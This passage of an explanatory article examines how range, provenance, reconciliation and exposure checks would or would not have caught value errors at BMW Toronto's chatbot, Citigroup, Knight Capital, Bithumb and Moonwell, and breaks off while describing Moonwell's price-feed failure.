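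BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer 27,162.79 dollars for a car, exactly what the customer still owed on the loan. The dealer had valued the car at close to 20,000, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that an employee spotted the problem and called to withdraw the offer, but the customer already had it in writing. The dealer honoured the original figure after CBC contacted it.

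The sales manager told CBC that Quinn was only supposed to pass on employees' offers, and that an employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for one. BMW Toronto now has employees present all buyback offers. They may well notice an odd figure that the chatbot would pass on, but the new rule doesn't prevent such a miscommunication.

The press accounts don't describe the software behind Quinn, so it is unclear whether the offer ever passed through a schema. If it had, 27162.79 would have been a valid amount. It would also have passed a range check that allowed, say, offers between 1,000 and 150,000 dollars to cover everything from old trade-ins to new sports cars. A separate range for each model would hardly help, because a 2021 X3 in good condition might be worth 27,000 dollars. To block this offer, the upper limit would have to depend on the condition of this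 particular car instead of being fixed.

A plausibility check could have caught this mix-up by flagging any offer that equals the customer's loan balance to the cent. The rule would raise few false alarms, though a dealer may sometimes deliberately offer exactly the loan balance. But someone has to think of the mix-up in advance, and the rule wouldn't have caught the error if the chatbot had used the repair estimate instead.

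Comparing the offer with a separate valuation is more general. The offer was 36% above 20,000 dollars, so a rule that allows a difference of 10% would have stopped it, whatever the source of the wrong number. The employee who called the customer presumably made much the same comparison, but only after the message had been sent. The rule requires an existing valuation, so if there is none, the software should hold the offer until an employee supplies one.

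### Checking where a value came from

That comparison is one form of provenance check. The other common forms work on the source text. For the keyboard update, the shop could have the model return the price before tax and the passage it came from along with the final price:

```json
{
  "product": "KB-2041",
  "price": 49.90,
  "net_price": 41.93,
  "passage": "KB-2041: EUR 41.93 before tax"
}
```

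Ordinary software can then run four tests:

1. The passage appears word for word in the manufacturer's email.
2. The passage contains both the product code and the price before tax.
3. The price before tax, multiplied by 1.19 and rounded to the cent, equals the final price.
4. The final price agrees with the manufacturer's price list, which the shop obtained separately.

The first test catches an invented value, because no passage in the email supports it. The third catches a price in cents or without tax. Both tests miss the error if the model takes the price of another keyboard in the same email, 40.25 euros before tax, because that passage is real and the multiplication correctly gives 47.90. The second test catches this error if the passage names the other keyboard, but it also raises false alarms whenever the email puts product codes and prices on different lines. A typing error by the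 manufacturer passes the first three tests, and only a check against the price list can reveal it.

The amount in BMW Toronto's offer was the loan balance, a real figure from the conversation, so a test that only searches the messages for 27,162.79 would find it. Recomputing the offer wouldn't work as a check either, because the value of a used car is partly a matter of judgement. The test has to establish that the number is an offer. The safest way is to have software copy the amount from the field where an employee enters the approved offer, so that the chatbot never supplies the number.

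Searching the source for the value has the same weakness as exact match in a benchmark. It would flag "25 to 35", which nobody in the meeting mentioned, but it would also flag "First of December" if they had said "December 1st". The model should therefore copy the passage word for word into a separate field, while the value can be in whatever format the shop's software requires.

Scanned documents are harder to check because software first has to turn the image into text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a small model read "Pike" in a street address as "PKWY". If the shop checks the address against that model's own transcript, the two match and the error passes. Catching it requires a second, independent reading of the page.

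Zhang and colleagues measured how well systems can point to their sources. A value counted only if it was right and the system marked its place on the page with a box that sufficiently overlapped the correct one. The best system scored 46.4%, or 84.9% when naming the right page was enough. The general-purpose models and coding agents scored zero because they don't return locations unless someone adds that feature.

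We can't calculate a catch rate from these scores because a wrong value earned no credit wherever its box was, so we don't know how often wrong values come with convincing locations. The scores do suggest how many false alarms to expect. The best system got about 95% of values right but located only about half of those precisely. If 5% of values are wrong and a reviewer rejects every value without a precise location, fewer than one in ten rejected values would be wrong, even if the reviewer catches every error. The check in the earlier shop example caught 90% of errors and flagged 1% of correct values, so at the same error rate, 83% of the values it flagged would be wrong. Accepting any value that names the right page would reduce false alarms to roughly a ninth of correct values, but a loan balance and a purchase price can easily be on the same page, so this check could miss one entered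 as the other.

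## Order limits in trading at Citigroup and Knight Capital

A range check needs only a fixed limit, whereas a provenance check needs the source of the value, so a range check is simple and fast enough to run on every order a bank sends to a stock exchange. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two occasions when such limits failed to stop an error. A person at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong field in 2022, and ordinary software at Knight Capital malfunctioned in 2012 after a technician missed one server during an update.

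### A dollar amount in the quantity field

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London trading business to sell futures on a worldwide share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a first hedge. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined the business, traders could enter the size of a sale in one field as a dollar value or in another as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of orders in 349 stocks totalling $444 billion.

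Both fields take a number, so 58,000,000 was well-formed in either. Another field on the screen should have revealed the mistake by showing the units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. But the price feed was down, and the software used −1 instead. The trader expected to see 58 million, saw −58,000,000 and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

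A share index can't have a negative price, so a range check would have caught the −1 before it hid the larger error. The form could also have required both the dollar value and the number of units. At the real price, 58 million dollars is about 7,500 units, so comparing the two fields would have exposed the order for 58 million units. That comparison also needs a price, so when the price is missing, the software should hold the order instead of substituting a number.

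### 711 warnings in one window

The order system then checked the basket against its limits. Some limits were soft blocks, which show a warning that the operator can override, and others were hard blocks, which the operator cannot override.

| Limit in London on 2 May 2022 | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | 100 million dollars | Soft |
| Value of one order | 50 million dollars | Soft |
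| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Soft |
| Value of one order | 2 billion dollars | Hard |
| Shares in one order | 200 million | Hard |
| Value of the whole basket | No limit | Hard |

The intended basket was below every value limit. The wrong one produced 711 warnings, which the system listed in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and overrode all the soft warnings with one click.

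The most important warning was about the total value of the basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that this warning was at the bottom of the list. It gave no amount because the system needed the missing market data to calculate one. The failed feed had now weakened two safeguards, the value on the order form and the warning about the total.

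A second window did show the total, 291 orders worth about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked OK to confirm them. Showing the right number was evidently not enough when the trader could dismiss it with a single click.

### What the hard blocks stopped

The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders and let the others continue to CitiSmart, Citigroup's automated trading system. The table uses the FCA's figures to show what happened to the basket from there.

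| Stage | Orders | Value in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | 248 |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | 196 |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | 7 |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | 189 |
| Suspended during selling | 242 | 163 |
| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6 |

The limit of 2 billion dollars per order was far too high for this basket. The intended sale covered 349 stocks and averaged about 166,000 dollars per order. In the wrong basket, the average order was about 1.3 billion dollars, so the limit blocked only the largest orders.

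The two regulators count the hard blocks differently. The FCA reports 58 cancelled orders, while the PRA reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks. An order that broke both hard limits could have produced two warnings, so seven such orders would explain the gap, although neither regulator gives this explanation. The dollar amounts differ because of seven other orders, which CitiSmart refused. In its press summary, the FCA says that controls blocked 255 billion dollars, which includes these refusals and the 248 billion stopped by hard blocks. The PRA's figure of 196 billion for the orders that got through is the amount before the refusals, and the FCA's 189 billion is the amount after them. CitiSmart refused the orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so only the 248 billion is evidence that the size limits worked.

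The hard blocks therefore stopped more than half of the basket by value, but the rest was over 3,000 times the intended sale. When 58 orders in a basket are impossibly large, the other 291 probably contain the same mistake. The system checked each order separately and had no hard limit that could reject the whole basket. A shop that receives a batch of price updates could avoid this by holding the whole batch if several prices in it break a hard limit.

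### Fourteen minutes of selling

The algorithm split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. While it was selling, four more controls suspended 242 orders. One of these controls suspends an order when the stock's price has moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. This control suspended only eight orders that day.

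People could also have intervened. CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass the alerts on. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and checking the news to find the cause. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

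The trader found the error by checking a total in Citigroup's risk system. It showed that the bank had sold 800 million dollars more than it held, and the figure was growing quickly. It should have shown that the bank held a position of about 1.1 billion dollars from the client's trade. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. By then Citigroup had sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost 48 million dollars. The loss could have been far larger, but the algorithm sold slowly, so less than 1% of the 189 billion dollars' worth of shares had reached buyers.

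### Fines and new limits

The FCA fined the business 27.8 million pounds and the PRA fined it 33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

Within eleven days, Citigroup cut its hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price-movement limit to 5%, and added a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident.

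A limit of 4 billion dollars would catch the error even though it is far above the intended sale of 58 million, because confusing dollars with units multiplied the value by more than 7,000. At that day's price, the limit would catch the same mistake on any intended sale above about 520,000 dollars.

Citigroup also added a hard block on any order above 95% of the stock's average daily trading. It already had one for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms, but not for those that used them. According to the FCA, this limit would have stopped every order in the basket, whereas the fixed limits stopped only 58. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its controls one system at a time. Tests that followed a mistaken order through all the systems might have revealed the gap.

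### Four million small trades at Knight Capital

A limit on the size of each order can't stop an error made up of many small orders. Knight Capital, an American broker, had a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. A yes-or-no field in each order was supposed to activate the new code. The same field had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, where "yes" still activated Power Peg.

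A schema would have accepted "yes" on all eight servers, because the value was valid and only the software's interpretation of it differed.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. As a result, when the market opened on 1 August 2012, Power Peg kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

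Those trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit low enough to block them would also have blocked much of Knight's normal business. Limits on the incoming orders couldn't have helped either, because the 212 customer orders were correct and the error arose after they had passed the earlier checks.

Knight's router did have a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the customer's order arrived. The limit didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. For orders it did cover, it would have allowed any number of trades within that range.

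### The two missing checks

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check is a form of reconciliation. For each customer order, let *q* be the number of shares ordered, *f* the number already traded, and *o* the number in orders that the router has sent but exchanges have not yet filled. The router may send another order only if the following remains true:

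$$f + o \le q$$

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. After ten purchases, *f* is 1,000, so the check blocks the eleventh order before it reaches the market, however small that order is. The shop could use the same rule to stop five copies of a 1,200-keyboard offer from exceeding its stock.

Knight already had the information it needed for this comparison. Another part of its system detected that the customer orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. Knight also had an account for trades it could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, and that account began to grow rapidly as soon as the market opened.

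The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had bought 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want and sold 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't own. Together, these positions were over 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

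The other missing check was a limit on the whole firm's exposure that would stop new orders automatically. With *v<sub>s</sub>* for the value of the firm's position in stock *s*, negative if it has sold shares it doesn't own, *w<sub>s</sub>* for the value of its unfilled orders in that stock, and *L* for the limit, one version is:

$$\sum_s \left(|v_s| + w_s\right) \le L$$

The absolute values prevent purchases and sales from cancelling out. Without them, Knight's two positions would have added up to only 350 million dollars. The formula also includes unfilled orders, which Knight's limits for its trading groups did not count.

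A limit on exposure takes effect later than a comparison of orders, because the total must first reach *L*, but it applies whatever the cause of the errors. Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011 after using test data to quote prices to the market. It responded with measures against that particular mistake, and the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly how to stop wrong orders from any system.

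Checks of this kind can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup turned off a redundant control in its router, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May, the router sent more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 per second, the PRA reports. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the check was disabled, and the exchange discovered the problem. Regularly testing the system with a known bad order would reveal such a failure earlier.

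### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a chance to fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, orders for early trading caused an internal system to send a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened.

Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Unlike Citigroup's trader, Knight's staff didn't have to dismiss anything. A message that needs action has to go to someone responsible for acting on it, and if the consequences are serious enough, the software should stop until that person responds.

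Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, whose review had to cover the automatic link between firm-wide limits and new orders. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under the Market Access Rule.

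### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and it was already in force when Knight's router failed. It covers brokers that have direct access to a stock exchange or provide it to others. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), their controls must be reasonably designed to do the following before an order goes out:

- Reject the order if it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit that applies to all their orders together.
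- Reject orders beyond appropriate limits on price or size, whether individually or over a short period.
- Reject orders that appear to be duplicates.
- Block orders that break other trading regulations or involve securities that the customer may not trade.

The broker must generally control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule covers all orders, whether a person typed them or a computer generated them, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

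Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so Knight could easily overlook a missing control.

### Choosing the number

The rule requires "appropriate" limits but gives no figures. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a credit or capital limit, how the limit reduces its exposure, and how it monitors whether the limit is still suitable.

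Merrill Lynch set some of its order limits far above normal trading volume. It capped orders for one stock at 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 traded on a typical day, so a single order equal to 63 days of trading could pass. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), ineffective limits contributed to at least 15 market disruptions, and two stocks briefly lost 99% of their value. Merrill paid $12.5 million. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* points out that the limits were hard blocks, so they were ineffective even though no one could override them.

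Tight limits have the opposite problem. They can produce so many warnings about correct orders that people learn to dismiss them. In November 2020, a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a window warning that some orders would carry a price limit. A software update had wrongly added those limits, but traders saw the window so often that it didn't stand out. The loss was minor. Three months earlier, Citigroup's auditors had reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Such checks would also have shown which warnings traders nearly always dismissed, and therefore which limits to adjust.

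No single limit allows large legitimate trades and also catches smaller mistakes. The client's trade on 2 May was worth more than a billion dollars, so the desk probably had legitimate reasons to trade baskets above 100 million. A hard limit of 100 million would have blocked those trades, while a limit of 4 billion on its own misses smaller mistakes. The table applies both limits to three possible errors in the 58-million-dollar sale, assuming the soft limit stays at 100 million.

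| Error | Value entered | Soft limit of 100 million | Hard limit of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped | 85 million | Passes | Passes |
| One extra zero | 580 million | Warning | Passes |
| Wrong field | 444 billion | Warning | Blocked |

The hard block stops the worst error even if nobody reads a warning. Stopping the extra zero still depends on someone reading the warning, and neither limit detects the swapped digits.

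### Making a hard block hold

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed these controls after a flash crash in May 2022. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that EU rules require hard blocks for algorithmic trading, and it strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower levels. A trader should have to take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order. Retyping the order might have made Citigroup's trader notice the wrong field. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

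ESMA wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set hard limits together, taking into account how much a stock normally trades and how volatile its price is. Traders shouldn't be able to change a hard limit themselves or evade it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in a system that quotes prices to clients, all without the required approval. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit.

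Hard blocks can also cause losses when only part of a transaction goes through. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of 20 million euros. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares through in time. Without the matching sale, the purchase moved the price, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars. Software that links the two orders can block or release them together.

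A soft block is of little use if a model writes the orders and no person is watching. The shop's software would have to hold the update until an employee approved it, or treat the limit as hard. It should also add up quantities across all the model's requests, because a model that retries after a rejection might split an order for 6,000 keyboards into five smaller orders that each pass.

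## A wrong unit at the Bithumb exchange

On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, was paying the winners of a promotion a total of 620,000 won (about 400 dollars). The employee entered the right numbers but set the unit to bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb's software credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60.5 trillion won (over 40 billion dollars).

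The exchange didn't have those coins. Like most exchanges, Bithumb keeps customers' coins in its own wallets and uses an internal ledger to record how many each customer owns. Raising a number in the ledger creates no bitcoin, but customers can sell whatever balance the ledger shows.

### Forty minutes on a Friday evening

The times of the error and of Bithumb's response come from the company's notice, as summarised in Hwang's *Bithumb*. The lowest price comes from Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026).

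| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | Bithumb credits the winners with bitcoin |
| 19:20 | Bithumb notices the error |
| About 19:30 | The price of bitcoin on Bithumb reaches its low |
| 19:35 | Bithumb starts blocking trading and withdrawals |
| 19:40 | All affected accounts are blocked |

Bitcoin had been trading on Bithumb at 97.64 million won, according to The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging*. It fell about 17%, to 81.11 million, as winners sold coins they didn't own. Prices on other Korean exchanges stayed more than 10% higher. The low came after Bithumb had noticed the error but before it had blocked anyone, so Bithumb needed a way to stop trading at once in addition to faster detection.

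The winners sold 1,788 bitcoin. Bithumb removed the other 618,212 by correcting the ledger, but it couldn't delete the coins that other customers had since bought. It covered those with company money, and by the next evening its holdings matched the ledger again. Bithumb also recovered the sellers' proceeds, except for the equivalent of about 125 coins. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, sellers had moved that money to their own accounts or used it to buy other cryptocurrencies.

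Bithumb promised to repay 110% of the losses of customers who had sold at the depressed price. Compensation came to about 2.5 billion won, some 4,000 times the planned prizes, according to data given to a member of parliament and reported in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026). Bithumb also went to court to freeze accounts holding about 7 bitcoin that users refused to return, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Lawyers quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Bitcoin Cashed Out in a Rush After Error* expected courts to order repayment but disagreed about whether keeping the money was a crime.

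Bithumb's notice puts the number of people who received bitcoin at 695, while Lee puts it at 249. The lower number fits the other figures better. The smallest prize was 2,000 won, according to Financial News' *Bithumb’s ‘60 Trillion Won Bitcoin’ Misallocation Incident* (2026), so 695 prizes would have come to at least 1.39 million won, more than twice the actual total. The 695 may be the number of people who took part in the promotion.

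Estimates of Bithumb's holdings range from 40,000 to 50,000 bitcoin. The most precise figure, from the company's report for the third quarter of 2025, is 42,794, of which 42,619 belonged to customers and 175 to Bithumb. By that count, the payout was 14.5 times the exchange's total holdings.

### A valid amount with a valid unit

The press accounts don't describe Bithumb's payment format, but a record for one of the smallest prizes might have looked like this:

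```json
{
  "recipient": "user-0417",
  "amount": 2000,
  "unit": "BTC"
}
```

Any schema for such payments would accept 2000 as the amount, because it is an ordinary sum in won, and BTC as the currency, because the exchange trades bitcoin. A range check on the amount alone would also pass the record, even with the limit set at 50,000, the largest prize. The two values are absurd only in combination, since 2,000 bitcoin were worth about 195 billion won.

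A separate maximum for each unit, say 50,000 for won and 0.001 for bitcoin, would have blocked this payment. But the bitcoin limit would need updating as the price changed, and a promotion with larger prizes would need higher limits.

The Korean brokerage Samsung Securities had made almost the same error in 2018. An employee entered a staff dividend as 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won per share owned, and the system credited 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist. Some employees sold theirs, and the share price fell sharply.

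### Three checks before the payment

Bithumb once required several people to approve a payout. Its chief executive told parliament on 11 February that the company had left this step out while upgrading its system, and had also failed to give promotions a separate account with its own limit. Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked whether the system could have credited 10 million bitcoin, the chief executive replied that in theory it could have.

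Ordinary software could have stopped the payout without anyone having to notice the error. The simplest check compares a payment's unit with the unit in the promotion's plan. The plan specified won, so the software would have rejected a payment in any other unit. This check needs no exchange rate, and it never rejects a correct payment as long as the plan is right.

A second check compares the total with the approved budget. Here it is easy to make a mistake that would have hidden Bithumb's error completely. The budget was 620,000 and the amounts added up to 620,000, so a program that compared the bare numbers would have found a perfect match. The software has to convert every amount to one currency first. With *a<sub>i</sub>* for the amount of payment *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* for the value of one of its units in won, and *B* for the budget in won, the rule is:

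$$\sum_i a_i r_i \le B$$

For the planned payout, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 and the total equals the budget. For the actual payout, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 97.64 million and the total is 60.5 trillion won. The conversion needs a reliable price, and omitting the conversion can itself be an error, as it was at the cryptocurrency lender Moonwell.

The third check compares the payment with the assets available for it. Bithumb's software did not block payouts larger than its holdings. Even a limit based on everything in the wallets would be too loose, because nearly all of those coins belonged to customers. If the employee had entered the wrong unit for only one winner, the resulting payout of 2,000 bitcoin would have been well below the 42,794 in the wallets but far more than the 175 that the company itself owned.

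A separate account for promotions would make this check even stricter. Bithumb could have put 620,000 won and no bitcoin into it before the payout. If the software blocks payments that would take an account below zero, any bitcoin payment from that account would have failed.

The table shows the results of applying the three checks to Bithumb's error and four variations, assuming that the company has 175 bitcoin, plenty of won and no separate promotions account.

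| Error | Unit matches plan | Total within budget | Company owns enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prizes in bitcoin | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| One 2,000-won prize in bitcoin | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An extra zero on every prize, in won | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Bitcoin in the plan and the budget too | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Two winners' prizes swapped | Passes | Passes | Passes |

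Any of the three would have stopped the real payout. The fourth row matters because the person who enters the payments may also have written the plan and made the same mistake in both. Catching the swapped prizes requires comparing the payments with the plan line by line, including each recipient's name.

### Reconciliation afterwards

All three checks run before the software credits anyone. Reconciliation runs afterwards and compares the coins in the ledger with the coins in the wallets. It doesn't rely on a record of intended payments, so it can also reveal a theft or a software fault.

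Bithumb's error was easy to see this way, because the total in its mobile app jumped from about 46,000 bitcoin to well over 660,000. But Bithumb reconciled its ledger only once a day, while its larger rival Upbit did so every five minutes. A five-minute schedule would have exposed the mismatch by about 19:05, and an automatic halt could then have stopped trading half an hour before Bithumb began blocking accounts.

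Some winners could still have sold in those five minutes. The newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) reports that an official at the parliamentary inquiry called the interval "very long" and wanted the ledger and wallets to match in real time. Even with real-time reconciliation, the exchange would have to reverse a wrong payment if the check ran after it credited the accounts.

A reconciliation that checks only whether the wallets hold enough to cover customers' balances would miss a mistaken credit of 100 bitcoin, worth almost 10 billion won, because Bithumb's 175 spare coins would cover it. To detect the error, the ledger has to include the company's own coins, and its total has to match the wallets' total, apart from deposits and withdrawals still in progress. Even then, reconciliation would miss a swap of two winners' prizes, because the swap would change neither total.

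### What the Korean regulator required

The Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator, set up an emergency team with other authorities and the exchanges' industry body, which inspected the country's five main exchanges. All five held at least as many coins as their books showed, according to MLex's *South Korea tightens crypto-exchange controls after Bithumb mistaken payout* (2026), but their safeguards against mistaken payouts were weak. *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026) reports that three reconciled only once every 24 hours, four had no automatic comparison between planned and actual payouts, and four let a single person approve a payout. Bithumb's gaps were therefore common in the industry.

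On 6 April, the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) set out new requirements. For promotions and other payments that staff enter by hand, exchanges must:

- use separate accounts;
- automatically block any payment that doesn't match the planned unit and quantity;
- have a third party cross-check the payment when someone enters it;
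- require higher levels of approval, and more than one approver, depending on the amount.

The automatic block is a hard block that would have stopped Bithumb's payout if the plan was correct. The cross-check is less reliable because a second person can overlook the unit as easily as the first. Like the budget check, the approval levels depend on converting the amount to won. Software that uses only the number 2,000 will send the payment to the lowest level. An approver is also more likely to notice the error if the screen shows 195 billion won.

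The other requirements limit the damage once a wrong payment has gone through. Exchanges must reconcile every five minutes and automatically halt transactions on a large mismatch. The FSC chose five minutes partly because at least one exchange already managed it and partly because of the load on computer systems. Outside accountants must verify the holdings every month instead of every quarter, and exchanges must publish the quantities of each asset in their wallets and ledgers.

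A week later, South Korea's central bank suggested that exchanges also consider circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move sharply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. A circuit breaker could have limited the price fall on Bithumb even if nobody had yet found the cause.

By October, all five exchanges were reconciling at least every five minutes, and Bithumb had been reconciling every two minutes since May. *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소* (임, 2026) reports these figures from the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms. The regulators had wanted the systems finished by May, but one exchange, Gopax, started only on 26 August. The figures cover reconciliation but not the automatic block on mismatched payments, which would do more to prevent another such payout.

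The supervisory service had also found weaknesses in Bithumb's internal controls. By early October it had received Bithumb's response and was preparing final sanctions. On 24 November, the FSC presented a bill that would make exchanges compensate users for losses from hacking or system failures even when not at fault (한 and 임, 2026, *디지털자산 거래소, 해킹·전산장애땐 과실 없어도 배상*). Exchanges that cause an incident by neglecting their duty to keep systems safe could be fined up to 10% of revenue. The bill would also require continuous checks of customers' assets. Some in the industry call the combination of automatic liability and large fines excessive.

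### When an AI agent writes the payment

A person chose the wrong unit at Bithumb, but an AI agent that makes payments can make the same mistake. The agent can also make an error in an extra conversion, because many payment systems expect amounts as a whole number of the smallest unit. Card payments are often in cents. Bitcoin has eight decimal places, and USDC, a digital token worth about one dollar, has six, so a payment of 50 USDC is entered as 50,000,000.

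Suppose the keyboard shop lets an agent pay a courier's bill of 50 USDC from a wallet containing 20,000. The agent uses bitcoin's eight decimal places instead of USDC's six and writes 5,000,000,000, which is 5,000 USDC. The payment is well-formed and the token is correct, so the unit check passes. The wallet holds enough to cover the payment, so the check against assets passes too. Only the comparison with the approved bill stops the payment, though it would also fail if the shop kept less than 5,000 USDC in the wallet.

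As with BMW Toronto's offers, the approved amount should come from a record the agent can't change, which here is the shop's accounting system. Better still, the agent can return the amount as 50 and the token as USDC, and ordinary software can look up the token's decimal places and convert the amount.

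## A price feed at Moonwell and comparison with past values

Moving a conversion into ordinary software helps only if the software converts correctly. On 15 February 2026, the cryptocurrency lender Moonwell activated a code change that omitted one multiplication, and its software began valuing a token worth about 2,200 dollars at 1.12 dollars. A developer had written the change partly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

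### Collateral and price feeds

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that take deposits of cryptocurrency and lend them out. The programs can't predict whether a borrower will repay, so each borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of equal value plus a bonus. Bots compete to do this.

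Moonwell gets its prices from a price feed (or oracle), which records market prices on the blockchain for other programs to read. According to a Moonwell governance text on Goverland, feeds such as Chainlink's write a new price at set intervals and whenever the market price has moved by a set percentage.

The token, cbETH, comes from the exchange Coinbase and represents ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that earns rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH buys about 1.12 ETH. Its dollar price is the product of two numbers:

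$$\frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{cbETH}} = \frac{\text{ETH}}{\text{cbETH}} \times \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{ETH}} \approx 1.12 \times 1{,}964 \approx 2{,}200$$

According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new configuration used only the first number. The value 1.12 was correct in ether, but the protocol treated it as dollars, the same kind of unit error as at Bithumb.

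### Four minutes and five days

The change took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC, and bots began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions, according to Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*. Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth 2,200 dollars, and borrowed 1,000 dollars. At the wrong price, a bot could repay about one dollar of the loan and take the whole token. The borrower would lose the collateral and have no reason to repay the remaining 999 dollars, which would become bad debt, meaning a loan with no collateral left to back it.

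A smaller group of users borrowed cbETH at the wrong price. If the protocol lent up to 80% of a deposit's value, a $100 deposit was enough to borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000.

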